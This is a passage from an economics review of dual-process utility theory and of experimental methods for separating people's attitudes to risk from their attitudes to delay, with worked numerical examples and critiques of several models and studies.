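| Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Bhatia (2015) | risk and time, separately | a sum in which willpower sets the weight on affect |
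| Fudenberg and Levine (2006, 2011) | risk and time, together | one self pays a cost to restrain the other |
| Schneider (2016, 2018) | risk and time, together | weighted average |

Schneider's model descends from Mukherjee's. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, which applies Mukherjee's model to doctors' choices, writes the value of a gamble with n possible outcomes as

V = γ × (1/n) × [v₁(x₁) + … + v₁(xₙ)] + (1 − γ) × k × [p₁ × v₂(x₁) + … + pₙ × v₂(xₙ)]

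Here γ is the weight on the affective system, so it corresponds to 1 − θ. The affective system gives every outcome the same weight, whatever its probability. Schneider objects that a 1 percent chance of $1 million would then feel as good as a 99 percent chance, which seems wrong even for System 1.

More seriously, equal weights can also violate first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble should become more attractive when some of its outcomes improve and none get worse. Suppose both value functions are linear, γ is 0.5 and k is 1. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth 50. Changing a 1% chance of nothing to a 1% chance of $1 improves the gamble, but the affective part drops from 50 to 33.67 because it now averages over three outcomes, and the value of the whole gamble drops to about 41.8. Rank-dependent weighting removes this fault, and Schneider proves that dual-process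 utility theory satisfies dominance at every θ.

The constant k in Mukherjee's formula also reflects the scaling problem. Given the two value functions, choices determine only the ratio of γ to (1 − γ) × k, so a person with a high γ and a high k can make the same choices as one with a low γ and a low k. Schneider's formula has no k, but the unit of u has the same effect.

McClure and colleagues modelled delay without risk. Their two systems discount at different rates but share a utility function. If the systems have equal weight and yearly discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, a payment loses 30 percent of its value in the first year and 24 percent of what remains in the second. The average is therefore present-biased even though each system discounts at a constant rate. But with only one utility function, the model is still separable, with a single discount function multiplied by u(x), so it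 cannot explain why people are more patient with larger sums. Schneider's model can, because its two systems differ in how they value money as well as in how they discount time.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Bhatia present their model in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation* (2015). The version for delayed rewards, reproduced in *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, assigns a deliberative value U and an affective value M to both the immediate and the later reward. U and M each sum the discounted rewards, but use different discount rates, and the person maximises U + h × M. The weight h falls as willpower rises, and rises when other demands occupy the mind. Suppose waiting a year reduces a reward's value by 5 percent under deliberation and by half under affect. Then $60 in a year has a U of 57 and an M of 30, while $50 today has a U and an M of 50. The person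 waits if h is below 0.35 and takes the $50 if h is higher.

This is algebraically very close to Schneider's average. Dividing Schneider's V by θ gives V₂ + [(1 − θ)/θ] × V₁, so an h of 0.35 corresponds to a θ of 0.74. In Schneider's model the weight is mainly a lasting trait, while in Loewenstein and colleagues' model it shifts with tiredness and distraction, so the same person could be patient in the morning and impatient at night. However, Loewenstein and colleagues applied their model to gambles and delays only separately.

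Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's model is the only one of the earlier four that covers options that are both risky and delayed. It has a long-run self, who cares about the future, and a short-run self, who cares only about the present. The long-run self can overrule the short-run self, but this takes self-control, which lowers utility by an amount that depends on how tempting the forgone option was. Schneider acknowledges that the model explains both the Keren and Roelofsma result and the one from Baucells and Heukamp, in which delay made people more willing to gamble.

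Schneider objects that Fudenberg and Levine's model is complicated and that it violates transitivity. Fudenberg and Levine concede that it is complicated, and with the economist Zacharias Maniadis they derived a simpler version in *An approximate dual-self model and paradoxes of choice under risk* (2014), which still produces the common ratio effect. Violating transitivity means that a person could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which people rarely do in experiments. Schneider's weighted average can't produce such a cycle because it gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options. Anyone who thinks that temptation depends on which options are available will count this as a weakness of Schneider's model.

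Schneider's formula also has no noise, so anyone who fits it to real choices has to add a choice function. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) instead puts the noise inside System 1, which chooses randomly but is more likely to pick more attractive options, while System 2 maximises utility. If this model is more accurate, more intuitive people should also be less consistent, and a logit rule with the same ε for everyone would miss this difference.

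## What does the dual-process model predict, and where does it need help?

Baucells and Heukamp asked people to choose between €9 for certain and an 80 percent chance of €12. Most took the €9 when both options paid immediately, and the gamble when both paid in three months. The model's simplified formula, in which System 2 neither discounts nor dislikes risk, reproduces both choices if u is the square root, Prelec's r is 0.5, θ is 0.5 and System 1's discount factor is 0.8 a month. Schneider uses the same weighting curve and discount factor in graphs of the model, as roughly plausible values.

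| | €9 for certain | 80% chance of €12 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁, paid now | 3.00 | 2.16 | 0.84 for the €9 |
| V₂, paid now or later | 9.00 | 9.60 | 0.60 for the gamble |
| V, paid now | 6.00 | 5.88 | 0.12 for the €9 |
| V₁, paid in 3 months | 1.54 | 1.11 | 0.43 for the €9 |
| V, paid in 3 months | 5.27 | 5.35 | 0.08 for the gamble |

The two systems prefer different options, and at first the difference in value between the options is larger for System 1. A three-month delay nearly halves that difference but leaves System 2's at 0.60, so the gamble wins. The choice switches at a delay of about a month and a half, although neither system's attitude to risk changes. A separable model has only one difference in value, which delay can shrink but never reverse.

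### Two gaps that shrink at different rates

The model's other reversals work in the same way. The systems disagree about two options, and a change to both options alters the two gaps by different proportions:

| Change to both options | Factor for System 1's gap | Factor for System 2's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Further delay of t | δᵗ | 1 |
| Prizes k times as large | √k, if u is the square root | k |
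| Odds cut from p to q | w(q)/w(p) | q/p |

Schneider's proofs all start with a person who is indifferent between two options, so the two systems' weighted gaps cancel out, and then show which system's preference wins after a change. Longer delays and larger prizes shift the choice towards System 2, smaller prizes shift it towards System 1, and the effect of lower odds depends on the weighting curve. The model therefore rules out reversals in the opposite direction for delays and prizes. If θ is 0 or 1, only one system's gap matters, so preferences don't reverse.

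People choose the option with the higher V₁ if their θ is below a switching point, which equals System 1's gap divided by the sum of the two gaps. For the €9 and the gamble, the switching point is 0.84/(0.84 + 0.60), or 0.58, when payment is immediate and 0.42 when it is three months away. Only people with a θ between 0.42 and 0.58 choose differently when payment is delayed. The next table gives switching points for the other experiments. These calculations, which are not in Schneider's papers, treat euros, dollars and guilders as the same unit and four weeks as a month.

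| System 1's favourite or System 2's favourite | Change | Switching point if δ = 0.8 | Switching point if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9 or 80% of €12 | 3 months' delay | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.58 → 0.15 |
| 100 guilders now or 110 in 4 weeks | 26 weeks' delay | 0.139 → 0.036 | 0.322 → 0.005 |
| 100 guilders now or 110 in 4 weeks | 50% odds | 0.139 → 0.123 | 0.322 → 0.293 |
| $7 now or $10 in a year | prizes × 100 | 0.45 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.08 |
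| 90% of €5 now or €5 in a month | €100 prize | no disagreement | 0.50 → 0.18 |

The second row is present bias, which appears even though each system discounts at a constant rate. When both payments are delayed by a further 26 weeks, System 1 barely distinguishes the two dates, while System 2 still values the extra 10 guilders. The third row is Keren and Roelofsma's reversal, in which uncertainty makes people more patient. The fourth is the magnitude effect. Multiplying the prizes by 100 multiplies the difference in value between the two options by 10 for System 1 and by 100 for System 2, so System 2, which is more patient, gains influence.

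The last row is subendurance. People take the risk for a €5 prize only if System 1 prefers the immediate gamble. The prize cancels out of System 1's comparison, so this happens only if δ is below w(0.9), which is 0.72. At a δ of 0.8, both systems prefer to wait.

At a δ of 0.8, no single θ fits even the first two rows. At a δ of 0.5, a θ of 0.3 lies between the two switching points in all five rows, so one set of parameters reproduces every majority choice. That is impressive for a model with so few parameters, although this δ makes System 1 extremely impatient, halving the value of money with each month of delay.

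The model gets the direction of the effects right, but their sizes are harder to match. Making both payments uncertain cut the share of people taking the 100 guilders from 82 to 39 percent. In the model, 50 percent odds reduce System 1's gap relative to System 2's by only 13 percent, and by at most 27 percent for any value of Prelec's r. About 43 people in every 100 would have to be close enough to indifference for a reduction of that size to change their choice, which would require a remarkably uniform group.

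All of these predictions hold θ fixed. Schneider's 2016 version lets θ rise when people name prices, which would explain an inconsistency that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. People choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but then ask a higher price for the unlikely one. Schneider notes that the unlikely prize had the higher expected value in 16 of the 18 pairs used in a 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, so more weight on System 2 would raise its price. A higher θ also explains why people in that study chose a smaller, sooner payment 74 percent of the time but priced it above the later one only 25 percent of the time. But until someone measures θ separately in choosing and pricing, the evidence that pricing raises θ is the same inconsistency that a higher θ is supposed to explain.

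### Larger prizes do not always make people cautious

Unlike any separable model, Schneider's model can produce both the magnitude effect and the peanuts effect, because larger prizes give more influence to System 2, which is patient and less attracted to long shots. But if System 2 is risk-neutral, the model produces the peanuts effect only when the sure sum is larger than the gamble's expected value, a condition that Schneider's proof assumes.

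The paper's illustration does not meet the condition. A sure $1 and a 1 percent chance of $100 have the same expected value, so System 2 is indifferent and System 1 decides. With r at 0.5, a 1 percent chance gets a weight of 11.7 percent, so System 1 values the gamble at 1.17 and the sure dollar at 1. Multiplying both prizes by 100 raises these values to 11.7 and 10. At any θ below 1, the person takes the gamble both times. In the original choice, the two systems would disagree only if the sure sum were between $1 and $1.37.

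Schneider acknowledges the case of equal expected values and points out that a slightly risk-averse System 2 is enough to handle it. Suppose System 2 values an amount x at x^0.9. The long shot is worth only 0.63 to System 2, and multiplying the prizes by 100 lowers the switching point from 0.31 to 0.07. Anyone with a θ between 0.07 and 0.31 gambles when the stakes are small and plays safe with $100.

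This repair does not work when the gamble has the higher expected value, a case that neither of Schneider's papers works through. If the prizes in the first example are multiplied by 100, the choice is between €900 and an 80 percent chance of €1,200. System 1's gap grows to 8.4 and System 2's to 60, so the switching point falls from 0.58 to 0.12. The model therefore predicts that people who take the sure €9 will gamble when €900 is at stake. Kahneman and Tversky's choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of 4,000 has the same proportions, and 80 percent of people took the sure sum, compared with 58 percent of those offered €9. The comparison is rough because the two groups were tested decades apart and the pounds were hypothetical, but it goes against the model.

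Making System 2 more risk averse helps the model explain the effect of stakes but undermines its prediction about delay. At an exponent of 0.9, System 2 still prefers the 80 percent chance. Below about 0.78, both systems prefer the sure sum, so no delay can make the person gamble. If both systems have power utility functions and delay encourages gambling for a given pair of options, larger prizes must encourage it too. A System 2 that became more risk averse as the stakes rose might avoid this problem, but the model would need another parameter.

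### Low odds should make people impatient

Of the reversals in the table of switching points, only Keren and Roelofsma's depends on the weighting curve. Schneider proves that uncertainty reduces impatience at all odds if the curve is convex, which means that it underweights every probability between 0 and 1. The 2016 version gives a more exact condition:

w(q)/w(p) < q/p

Here p is the original probability and q is the lower one. If the payments start out certain, the condition is w(q) < q. Prelec's curve, which gives a 50 percent probability a weight of 0.435, meets this condition, as do most of the curves that researchers have estimated. Schneider notes that this condition is enough for the choices that Keren and Roelofsma offered.

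Most estimated curves, however, have an inverse-S shape like Prelec's and overweight low probabilities. With Prelec's curve, the prediction reverses at odds below 37 percent. At 10 percent odds, System 1's gap between the two guilder payments falls to 22 percent of its original size, while System 2's falls to 10 percent. The switching point rises from 0.14 to 0.26, so someone with a θ of 0.2 would wait for a certain 110 guilders but take the immediate 100 if both payments had only a 10 percent chance. With r at 0.5, people are most patient at odds of about 78 percent.

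Assuming a convex curve would remove the reversal, but it would also remove the peanuts effect. In Schneider's other example of that effect, people spend a dollar on a ticket that has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million. When both amounts are a thousand times larger, they keep the $1,000 and pass up the same odds of winning $1 billion. In the model, people buy the first ticket only if System 1 overweights tiny probabilities. More generally, the peanuts effect requires w(q)/q to be larger than w(p)/p, and the effect of uncertainty on patience requires it to be smaller. An inverse-S curve can satisfy one condition at low probabilities and the other at high ones, but no curve can satisfy both for the same pair of probabilities.

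The evidence does not settle whether the reversal at low odds is real. Onculer found that risk made people more impatient and that delay made them less risk averse. The model predicts the effect of delay, but if the comparison starts from certainty, it allows the effect of risk only at odds below 37 percent. Letting θ rise in pricing tasks would not help, because θ does not appear in the condition that sets this limit.

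Reddinger's experiment with tedious tasks tested odds as low as 10 percent, and a 2024 draft also gives estimates for the levels in between. The present-bias factor, where 1 means no bias, was 0.58 when a choice was certain to count, 0.68 at 50 percent odds, 0.92 at 20 percent and 1.01 at 10 percent. Reddinger could not distinguish the first two figures statistically, but the overall trend is towards less bias at lower odds. This trend seems to count against an inverse-S curve, but it is not a clean test because present bias and impatience are different things in Schneider's model. Present bias requires both systems, so if System 1 almost entirely determines choices at low odds, a person could become more impatient and less present-biased at once. Repeating the guilder choice at 10 percent odds would be a better test.

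Delay also counteracts the overweighting of small probabilities. System 1 gives an immediate 1 percent chance a weight of 11.7 percent, but at a δ of 0.8 the weight falls below 1 percent after about eleven months. Schneider suggests this is why people can overweight their chances in a weekly lottery but underweight remote dangers such as natural disasters or the health risks of addiction.

### Aversion to uncertain dates disappears when the dates are far apart

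Suppose a prize arrives either on a fixed date or, depending on a coin toss, earlier or later by the same amount of time. System 2 does not discount, so it is indifferent and System 1 decides. Let D be System 1's discount factor between the fixed date and the later date. Schneider's inequality for preferring the fixed date then simplifies to

w(0.5) < D/(1 + D)

As the possible dates move closer together, D approaches 1 and the right side approaches one half, so any curve that underweights an even chance produces aversion to uncertain dates if the dates are close enough. As the dates move apart, D falls and the right side falls towards zero, so the person must eventually prefer the coin toss. With r at 0.5 and δ at 0.8 a month, the preference switches once the dates are about five weeks either side of the fixed one, the same spread as in Schneider's example of 5 or 15 weeks against 10. Schneider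 correctly says only that the inequality "can hold", but the 2016 version lists w(0.5) < 0.5 as the requirement for the effect without adding that this is not enough.

Real people dislike much wider spreads. Ikink and colleagues cite two studies in which people preferred a 6-month wait to an even chance of waiting 1 or 11 months. One of them, *Intertemporal choice under timing risk* (Onay and Öncüler, 2007), reported three experiments that also suggested people weight uncertain dates by rank, as System 1 does. With δ at 0.8, w(0.5) would have to be below 0.25 to produce the preference for the 6-month wait, but Prelec's curve never goes below 0.37 at even odds. With r at 0.5, δ would have to be above 0.95.

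But subendurance requires a δ below 0.72, as the €5 choice showed, and no value of Prelec's r reconciles the two requirements. The conflict is not decisive, because the two results came from different groups and only 57 percent of people preferred the risky €5. System 1 could have both preferences if it used quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a one-off penalty for any delay. But Schneider presents the model's ability to produce present bias without assuming it as an advantage.

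Chan and Toyoizumi's model, which treats delay as a chance that the reward never arrives, predicts the opposite, that aversion grows as the dates move apart. An experimenter could test the two models against each other by widening the spread of dates while keeping the average delay constant.

*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) proves that someone like System 1, who discounts at a constant rate and prefers fixed dates to uncertain ones, must sometimes want the larger of two prizes paired with the later date. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets $156.25 or $100, with one prize paid now and the other in a month. If the larger prize is the one paid now, V₁ is 9.96. If the smaller prize is the one paid now, both outcomes are worth 10 to System 1, so V₁ is 10. The expected payment is the same either way, so at any θ below 1 the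 person would rather have the $156.25 paid later. The margin is tiny, but most people would probably find the preference strange.

### Distant payments

If System 2 does not discount, a delayed payment x is always worth more than θ × x. With a δ of 0.8 a month, System 1's contribution is practically zero after ten years, so the model predicts that a person with almost any θ above 0 would choose $101 in fifty years over $100 in ten.

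Letting System 2 discount slowly solves this problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month, the model predicts a clear preference for the $100. Schneider's claim that the model's results survive this change is right about the effects of delay but too strong for uncertain dates. A System 2 that discounts at a constant rate prefers an uncertain date to a fixed one with the same average, as any discounted expected utility model does. Suppose people choose between $100 in two months and $100 that is equally likely to arrive in one month or three. If System 2 does not discount, everyone with a θ below 1 chooses the fixed date. With a discount factor of 0.99, only people with a θ below 0.85 do, and with a factor of 0.95, only those with a θ below 0.19 do.

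A more useful consequence, also not in Schneider's papers, is that the value of money becomes more nearly proportional to the amount as the delay grows, because the curved part of V shrinks with delay and the straight part does not. For the person in the first example, €18 today is worth 1.85 times as much as €9 today, while €18 in a year is worth 1.99 times as much as €9 in a year. Power functions with exponents of 0.89 and 0.99, respectively, fit these ratios.

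A researcher who fitted a separable model to this person's choices might therefore estimate a straighter value function for delayed payments than for immediate gambles. Cheung's 2019 experiment found a difference in this direction, but it also found no correlation between the two curves within individuals, which is harder to explain if both come from the same u and θ. The typical intertemporal choice also includes an immediate payment, which would make the difference in fitted exponents smaller. Simulating choices from Schneider's model and fitting separable models to them would show whether the difference is large enough to detect, but this remains untested.

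## Which experiments can separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time?

Someone who takes $100 now over $110 in a year may be impatient, or may simply not get much out of the extra $10. Asking for more choices of the same kind does not help. Suppose Ann has a linear value function and a discount factor of 0.9 a year, while Ben has a square-root value function and a discount factor of 0.949, which is the square root of 0.9. Ann takes x now over y in t years whenever

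x > 0.9ᵗ × y

and Ben does so whenever

√x > 0.949ᵗ × √y

Squaring both sides of Ben's condition gives Ann's, so they make the same choice between any two single payments. This holds even though a year's delay reduces the value of a payment by 10 percent for Ann and only 5 percent for Ben.

With a power function v(x) = xᵃ, such choices reveal only the combination δ^(1/a), not δ or a separately. Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutierrez (2019), in *Random models for the joint treatment of risk and time preferences*, write that researchers often forget this and treat δ as a measure of patience. In their example, one person has a δ of 0.97 and a square-root value function, and another has a δ of 0.95 and a linear one. The first person has the higher δ but is less patient, valuing a dollar paid one period later at 94 cents today, while the second values it at 95 cents.

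An experimenter can tell Ann and Ben apart by offering them either gambles or payments on two dates. An even chance of $100 is worth $50 to Ann and $25 to Ben. Ann values $50 now plus $50 in a year at $95 today, while Ben values it at about $190 because getting a second $50 on the same day adds so little for him. Few people would trade $190 today for $100 in two instalments, so a utility curve that describes someone's choices between gambles may poorly predict how they spread money over time.

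### Price lists for gambles and for dates

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, used gambles to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. They gave 253 Danish adults two kinds of price lists, which are tables of choices whose terms change from row to row. In the first kind, people chose between a safer and a riskier gamble as the odds of the better prize rose, and the row at which they switched showed how curved their value function was. In the second, they chose between a sum on one date and a larger sum later, with the interest rising down the list. The economists then used the curvature from the gambles to estimate the discount rate.

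Because most participants disliked risk, the correction lowered the estimated discount rate from about 25 percent a year with a linear value function to about 10 percent. The lower rate is much closer to what economists consider reasonable.

Psychologists and neuroscientists usually measure impulsivity only from choices about delayed payments. Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2018), in *Risk preferences impose a hidden distortion on measures of choice impulsivity*, found that fitting the standard hyperbolic model to such choices gives biased discount rates, and that people who differ only in their attitude to risk can appear to differ in impulsivity. Suppose two people both discount hyperbolically with an h of 0.1 a month. For the first, who has a linear value function, $100 in a year is worth $45 today. For the second, who has a square-root value function, it is worth $21. A researcher who assumes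 that both functions are linear will estimate an h of 0.32 for the second person and conclude that they are three times as impulsive as the first.

All of this assumes that the utility curve estimated from gambles also applies to delays, which paired price lists cannot test. Apesteguia and colleagues show for power functions that a model with one curve and a model with separate curves for risk and time fit this kind of data equally well, so the experimenter has to choose between them in advance.

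The gambles may not measure the value of money. Andersen and colleagues relied on expected utility, which excludes probability weighting. If someone has a linear value function but gives an even chance a weight of 0.455, they will value a coin toss for $100 at $45.50. A researcher using expected utility would have to attribute this caution to the value function, so they would estimate an exponent of 0.88 instead of 1 and then apply it to choices that involve no probabilities. Alaoui and Penta (2025) raise a more basic problem in *What's in a u?*, arguing that even under expected utility, a person's risk attitude depends on both how much they value extra money and a separate attitude to "pure risk".

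### Budgets split between two dates

In a convex time budget, people divide money between two dates instead of choosing one. Ann would put everything on whichever date gave her more after discounting, while Ben would divide the money and move it gradually toward the later date as the interest rate rose. Researchers can therefore estimate the discount factor and the curvature of the value function together, without using gambles. When Andreoni and Sprenger first used the method, they found discount rates well below the usual estimates and only slight curvature.

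In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) then made the payments risky. Each of 80 students in San Diego made 84 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between a payment one week away and another four or eight weeks after that. A token was worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the sooner one, so waiting earned between nothing and 43 percent. Right after the students made their decisions, a separate roll of a ten-sided die for each date determined whether that payment would be sent.

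The economists took great care to make the students trust that they would be paid, because any doubt about the later payment would have looked like impatience. The students lived on campus, addressed their own envelopes and received cheques in locked mailboxes, and all 80 said they expected the money to arrive.

Under discounted expected utility, a person who splits the tokens chooses the amounts c₁ and c₂ so that

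v′(c₁) / (δᵏ × v′(c₂)) = (1 + r) × p₂/p₁

Here v′ is the value of one more dollar, k is the time between the payments, r is the interest earned by waiting, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each payment arrives. Only the ratio of the probabilities matters, so cutting both from 100 to 50 percent should change nothing. This is an intertemporal version of the common ratio test.

Eighty-five percent of the students violated the prediction that their allocations would stay the same, on average in more than 11 of their 14 opportunities. When payments were certain, 81 percent of allocations put every token on one date, compared with 26 percent when payments had a 50 percent chance of being made. With no interest, students allocated more to the sooner date when payments were certain than when they were risky, but at high interest rates they allocated less.

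The crossing makes the result hard to explain. If people weight the odds of each payment separately, w(0.5) multiplies both payments and cancels. If the weighting varied with delay, it would not cancel, but it would act like a change in the interest rate and shift money towards the same date at every rate. A single product of w, d and v therefore cannot produce a crossing, whatever the shape of each function.

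Andreoni and Sprenger also varied the odds so that only one payment was certain. Students gave the certain payment, whether sooner or later, about 15 percentage points more of the budget than they gave the same payment when both odds were halved. But discounted expected utility predicted allocations well when neither payment was certain. Parameters estimated from decisions in which both payments had 50 percent odds explained 88 percent of the variation in average allocations when the sooner payment had 50 percent odds and the later one 40 percent, and 58 percent when those odds were reversed.

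The economists concluded that people have a preference for certainty itself, and that present bias may be one of its effects, because money today is certain while future money rarely is. In this experiment the sooner payment was always a week away, so the appeal of immediate cash cannot explain the result. A drawback of this explanation is that models with a separate value function for certain outcomes violate first-order stochastic dominance, as Mukherjee's model can.

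Another weakness is that students can borrow and save outside the laboratory. The lowest positive interest rate offered was equivalent to 38 percent a year. A student with access to cheaper credit should have put every token on the later date at any positive rate, however impatient they were. This could account for many of the all-or-nothing allocations under certainty, which would then be weak evidence about the value function.

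### Spreading the risk

Three replies to Andreoni and Sprenger appeared in the same journal in 2015, and all three explained the crossing without a special taste for certainty. One explanation is that students split their tokens between dates to reduce risk. If both payments have 50 percent odds, students who put every token on one date have a 50 percent chance of getting nothing from their tokens. Splitting the tokens reduces this to 25 percent, because separate dice rolls decide the two payments. When both payments are certain, students don't have this reason to split.

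Cheung (2015), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, a comment that shares its main title with the original, tested this by letting a single lottery decide both payments, so that splitting money between dates gave no protection against risk. The effect shrank by half, which suggests that spreading the risk is at most part of the explanation. The effect disappeared when Cheung used price lists instead of budgets, but that test is less informative. People cannot divide the options in a price list, so the greater willingness to spread money across dates found in the original experiment has little chance to show up.

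Miao and Zhong offered a similar account, with separate parameters for a person's dislike of risk and dislike of uneven payments over time. Andreoni and Sprenger replied that in most theories with two such parameters, the difference disappears when people learn the outcome before any money arrives, as the students did. They accepted that the formula still fits the data. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues also concluded that adding up values across dates misrepresents people's preferences, because separate experiments have found that people like to spread risks over time.

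### Does the mind settle the odds or the dates first?

Epper and Fehr-Duda's reply keeps probability weighting but applies it to whole streams of payments. At 50 percent odds, a student who splits the tokens is equally likely to receive both payments, only the sooner, only the later, or neither. If the sooner payment is worth more, Prelec's curve at r = 0.65 gives these four outcomes weights of 0.290, 0.165, 0.186 and 0.359. The outcomes that include the sooner payment have a total weight of 0.455, and those that include the later payment have a total weight of 0.476.

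The less valuable payment gets about 5 percent more weight, which favors making the two payments more equal. This shifts money away from the sooner date when there is no interest and away from the later date when interest is high, so the curves cross. But 5 percent is a small difference, and at 50 percent odds most students still split their tokens when the interest was 11 percent or more. To explain that, Prelec's curve would have to be combined with a substantially curved value function, but the value function appeared to be nearly linear when payments were certain.

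Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017), in *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams*, designed an experiment to test whether people evaluate the risk at each date separately ("risk-first") or evaluate whole payment streams ("time-first"). A risk-first person might be indifferent between a sure $10 in a week and an even chance of $20 in a week. If both options also include a separate 90 percent chance of $19 in four weeks, that person values the addition equally in both cases and stays indifferent.

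A time-first person does not. With Prelec's curve at r = 0.65, the chance of $19 gets a weight of w(0.9) = 0.79 beside the sure $10, but beside the gamble it gets

w(0.45) + w(0.95) − w(0.5) = 0.83

So the person should now prefer the gamble. If the added chance is 10 percent instead of 90, the two weights are 0.18 and 0.16, and the person should prefer the sure $10.

The experiment tested 144 undergraduates. In ordinary gambles they showed the usual pattern of probability weighting. From this pattern, the economists predicted that 70 percent of them would change their preferences in particular directions if they were time-first. Preferences changed in about half of the cases, but the direction matched the time-first prediction no more often than chance. Preferences also changed about half the time in questions where a time-first person should rarely have changed. The economists conclude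 that people are risk-first and that their choices are noisy.

With this much noise, the experiment could have missed a small time-first effect. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, whose crossing curves rule out risk-first weighting, as the paper acknowledges. When Apesteguia and colleagues re-estimated convex-budget data, a model that discounted first and then dealt with the risk fit people's choices best. They also found that plain discounted expected utility could produce both all-or-nothing and split allocations if each person's parameters varied from choice to choice, so this variation may account for some of the apparent anomaly.

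The order matters for dual-process utility theory because System 1 weights whole streams, which makes it time-first. The 2017 result is evidence against that part of Schneider's formula, though the order makes no difference to System 2.

### Measuring value over time without gambles

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, measured the value function for delayed payments without using any risk. They offered packages that combined a sum now with a sum later, and used a series of choices to find the amount G that a person would accept today in place of the package:

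v(G) = v(sum now) + d × v(sum later)

The delay was always the same, so the economists had only one unknown discount factor, d, and could infer the shape of v from the different sums. The same people also valued gambles with similar amounts. The economists allowed for probability weighting and did not restrict the discount function, so they avoided two of the assumptions behind the earlier designs.

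In Rotterdam, where the delay was a year, the median student valued €200 in a year at €181 today. With a linear value function, d is then 0.905, and a package of €400 now and €500 in a year should be worth €852.50. This is exactly the median answer. The value function estimated from the students' gambles implies that they would have wanted about €1,100 for the package, more than the €900 it contained. (Neither prediction is in the paper.)

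The estimates also suggest that the value function for gains is more curved under risk than over time. The economists used an exponential function whose coefficient is 0 when the function is linear and rises as it becomes more curved. For gains in Rotterdam, the coefficient was 0.87 under risk and 0.03 over time. In a second experiment in Paris, with a six-month delay and a 1 in 20 chance of playing for real money, it was 1.60 under risk and approximately zero over time. The two coefficients showed no clear correlation across individuals (0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris), but with only 65 and 50 people in the analyses, a modest correlation could have gone undetected.

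The two domains also differed in loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A coefficient of 2 means that losses count double. The average was 1.99 for gambles and 1.45 for delayed payments in Rotterdam, and 1.44 and 1.15 in Paris. One possible reason is that a person who loses money on one date and gains some on another gets both outcomes, so the gain can partly make up for the loss, whereas a gamble gives them only one or the other.

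A simpler explanation for the near-linear function is that people just added up the sums in each package. Abdellaoui and colleagues found 4 students in Paris and 9 in Rotterdam whose answers for gains were equal or close to the totals, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. A harder objection to dismiss is that people may treat money on different dates as interchangeable because they don't have to spend it when it arrives. In that case a linear function describes cash payments but may not describe meals, holidays or health. The method also assumes that values on different dates add up. In Paris, loss aversion depended on whether the gain or the loss came later, which contradicted the model.

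When the Rotterdam experiment repeated some choices close to a student's point of indifference, students also gave the same answer more often for delayed payments (91 percent) than for gambles (83 percent). This agrees with Fidanoski and colleagues' finding that risk and delay need separate choice functions, but the difference did not appear in Paris, where interviewers recorded the answers.

Cheung's 2019 experiment reached a similar result by adapting a well-known price list for gambles to payments over time. It found that the value function for delayed payments was slightly curved. Allowing for this curve reduced discount rates only modestly compared with assuming a straight line, while using the curve from a risk task reduced them considerably more. If this holds generally, much of the fall from 25 to 10 percent in Denmark came from using a curve that does not apply to delayed payments.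 The same doubt applies to the corrected measures of impulsivity, because ignoring risk attitude biases a discount rate only if the same value function applies to both risky and delayed payments.

Abdellaoui and colleagues recommend two functions for options that are both risky and delayed. The first converts each gamble into the sure amount it is worth, and the second converts those amounts into their value today. This risk-first procedure would suit the students in the 2017 experiment, but another order fits the convex-budget data better.

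### Budgets with curved limits

The all-or-nothing allocations are a practical problem for convex time budgets in general. Gerhardt and Suchy (2024), in *Estimating Preference Parameters from Strictly Concave Budget Restrictions*, list eighteen studies. Among those that report the share of such allocations, it ranges from 23 to 88 percent and is mostly well above 40. These allocations provide little information, because a person who puts everything on the later date at 5 percent interest might have done the same at 2 or 20 percent. Researchers also can't use them to distinguish someone with a linear value function from someone who values each extra dollar more than the last, since both put everything on one date.

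Gerhardt and Suchy's solution is to bend the budget line. In an ordinary budget the interest rate is the same for every token. In theirs, the amounts must satisfy

c₁^1.4 + (c₂/R)^1.4 = m^1.4

where m is the most a person can receive at the sooner date and R is 1 plus the interest rate. The more someone has already moved to one date, the less they gain by moving another euro there, so even a person with a linear value function stops before the end. At 5 percent interest, a patient person with a linear function would choose a sooner payment of about 84 percent of the later one, while a person with a logarithmic function would choose about 95 percent. With a straight budget line, the person with the linear function would take nothing at the sooner date.

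They tested the method online with 100 people in an experiment on risk and 100 in one on time, half of whom did both. Everyone faced straight and curved budgets. Curved budgets reduced all-or-nothing allocations by 63 percent for risk and 87 percent for time. They also revealed that about 9 percent of people in the risk experiment were risk-loving, which straight budgets cannot show. Individual estimates from the two kinds of budget were highly correlated, so the method mostly makes the older results more precise and does not overturn them.

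Repeating Andreoni and Sprenger's comparison using curved budget limits would show whether the value function differs for certain and risky payments, because far fewer students would choose the ends of the budget. Curved limits would still leave an incentive to spread risk when separate dice decide the payments, and they would not settle whether people are risk-first or time-first.

Luckman and colleagues approach the question differently, by fitting models with one or two value functions to the same person's choices and comparing the fit. Among the economists' designs, Cheung drew two distinctions in a 2016 survey: whether a design assumes that one value function serves both risk and time, and whether it yields an estimate of the curvature. In 2024 Cheung still saw no "methodological gold standard" for measuring time preference. Each design separates risk from time only with the help of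 an assumption:

| Design | What identifies the value function | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between single dated payments | Nothing | The value function is linear |
| Paired price lists (Andersen and colleagues) | Gambles | The same function applies to delays, and people do not distort probabilities |
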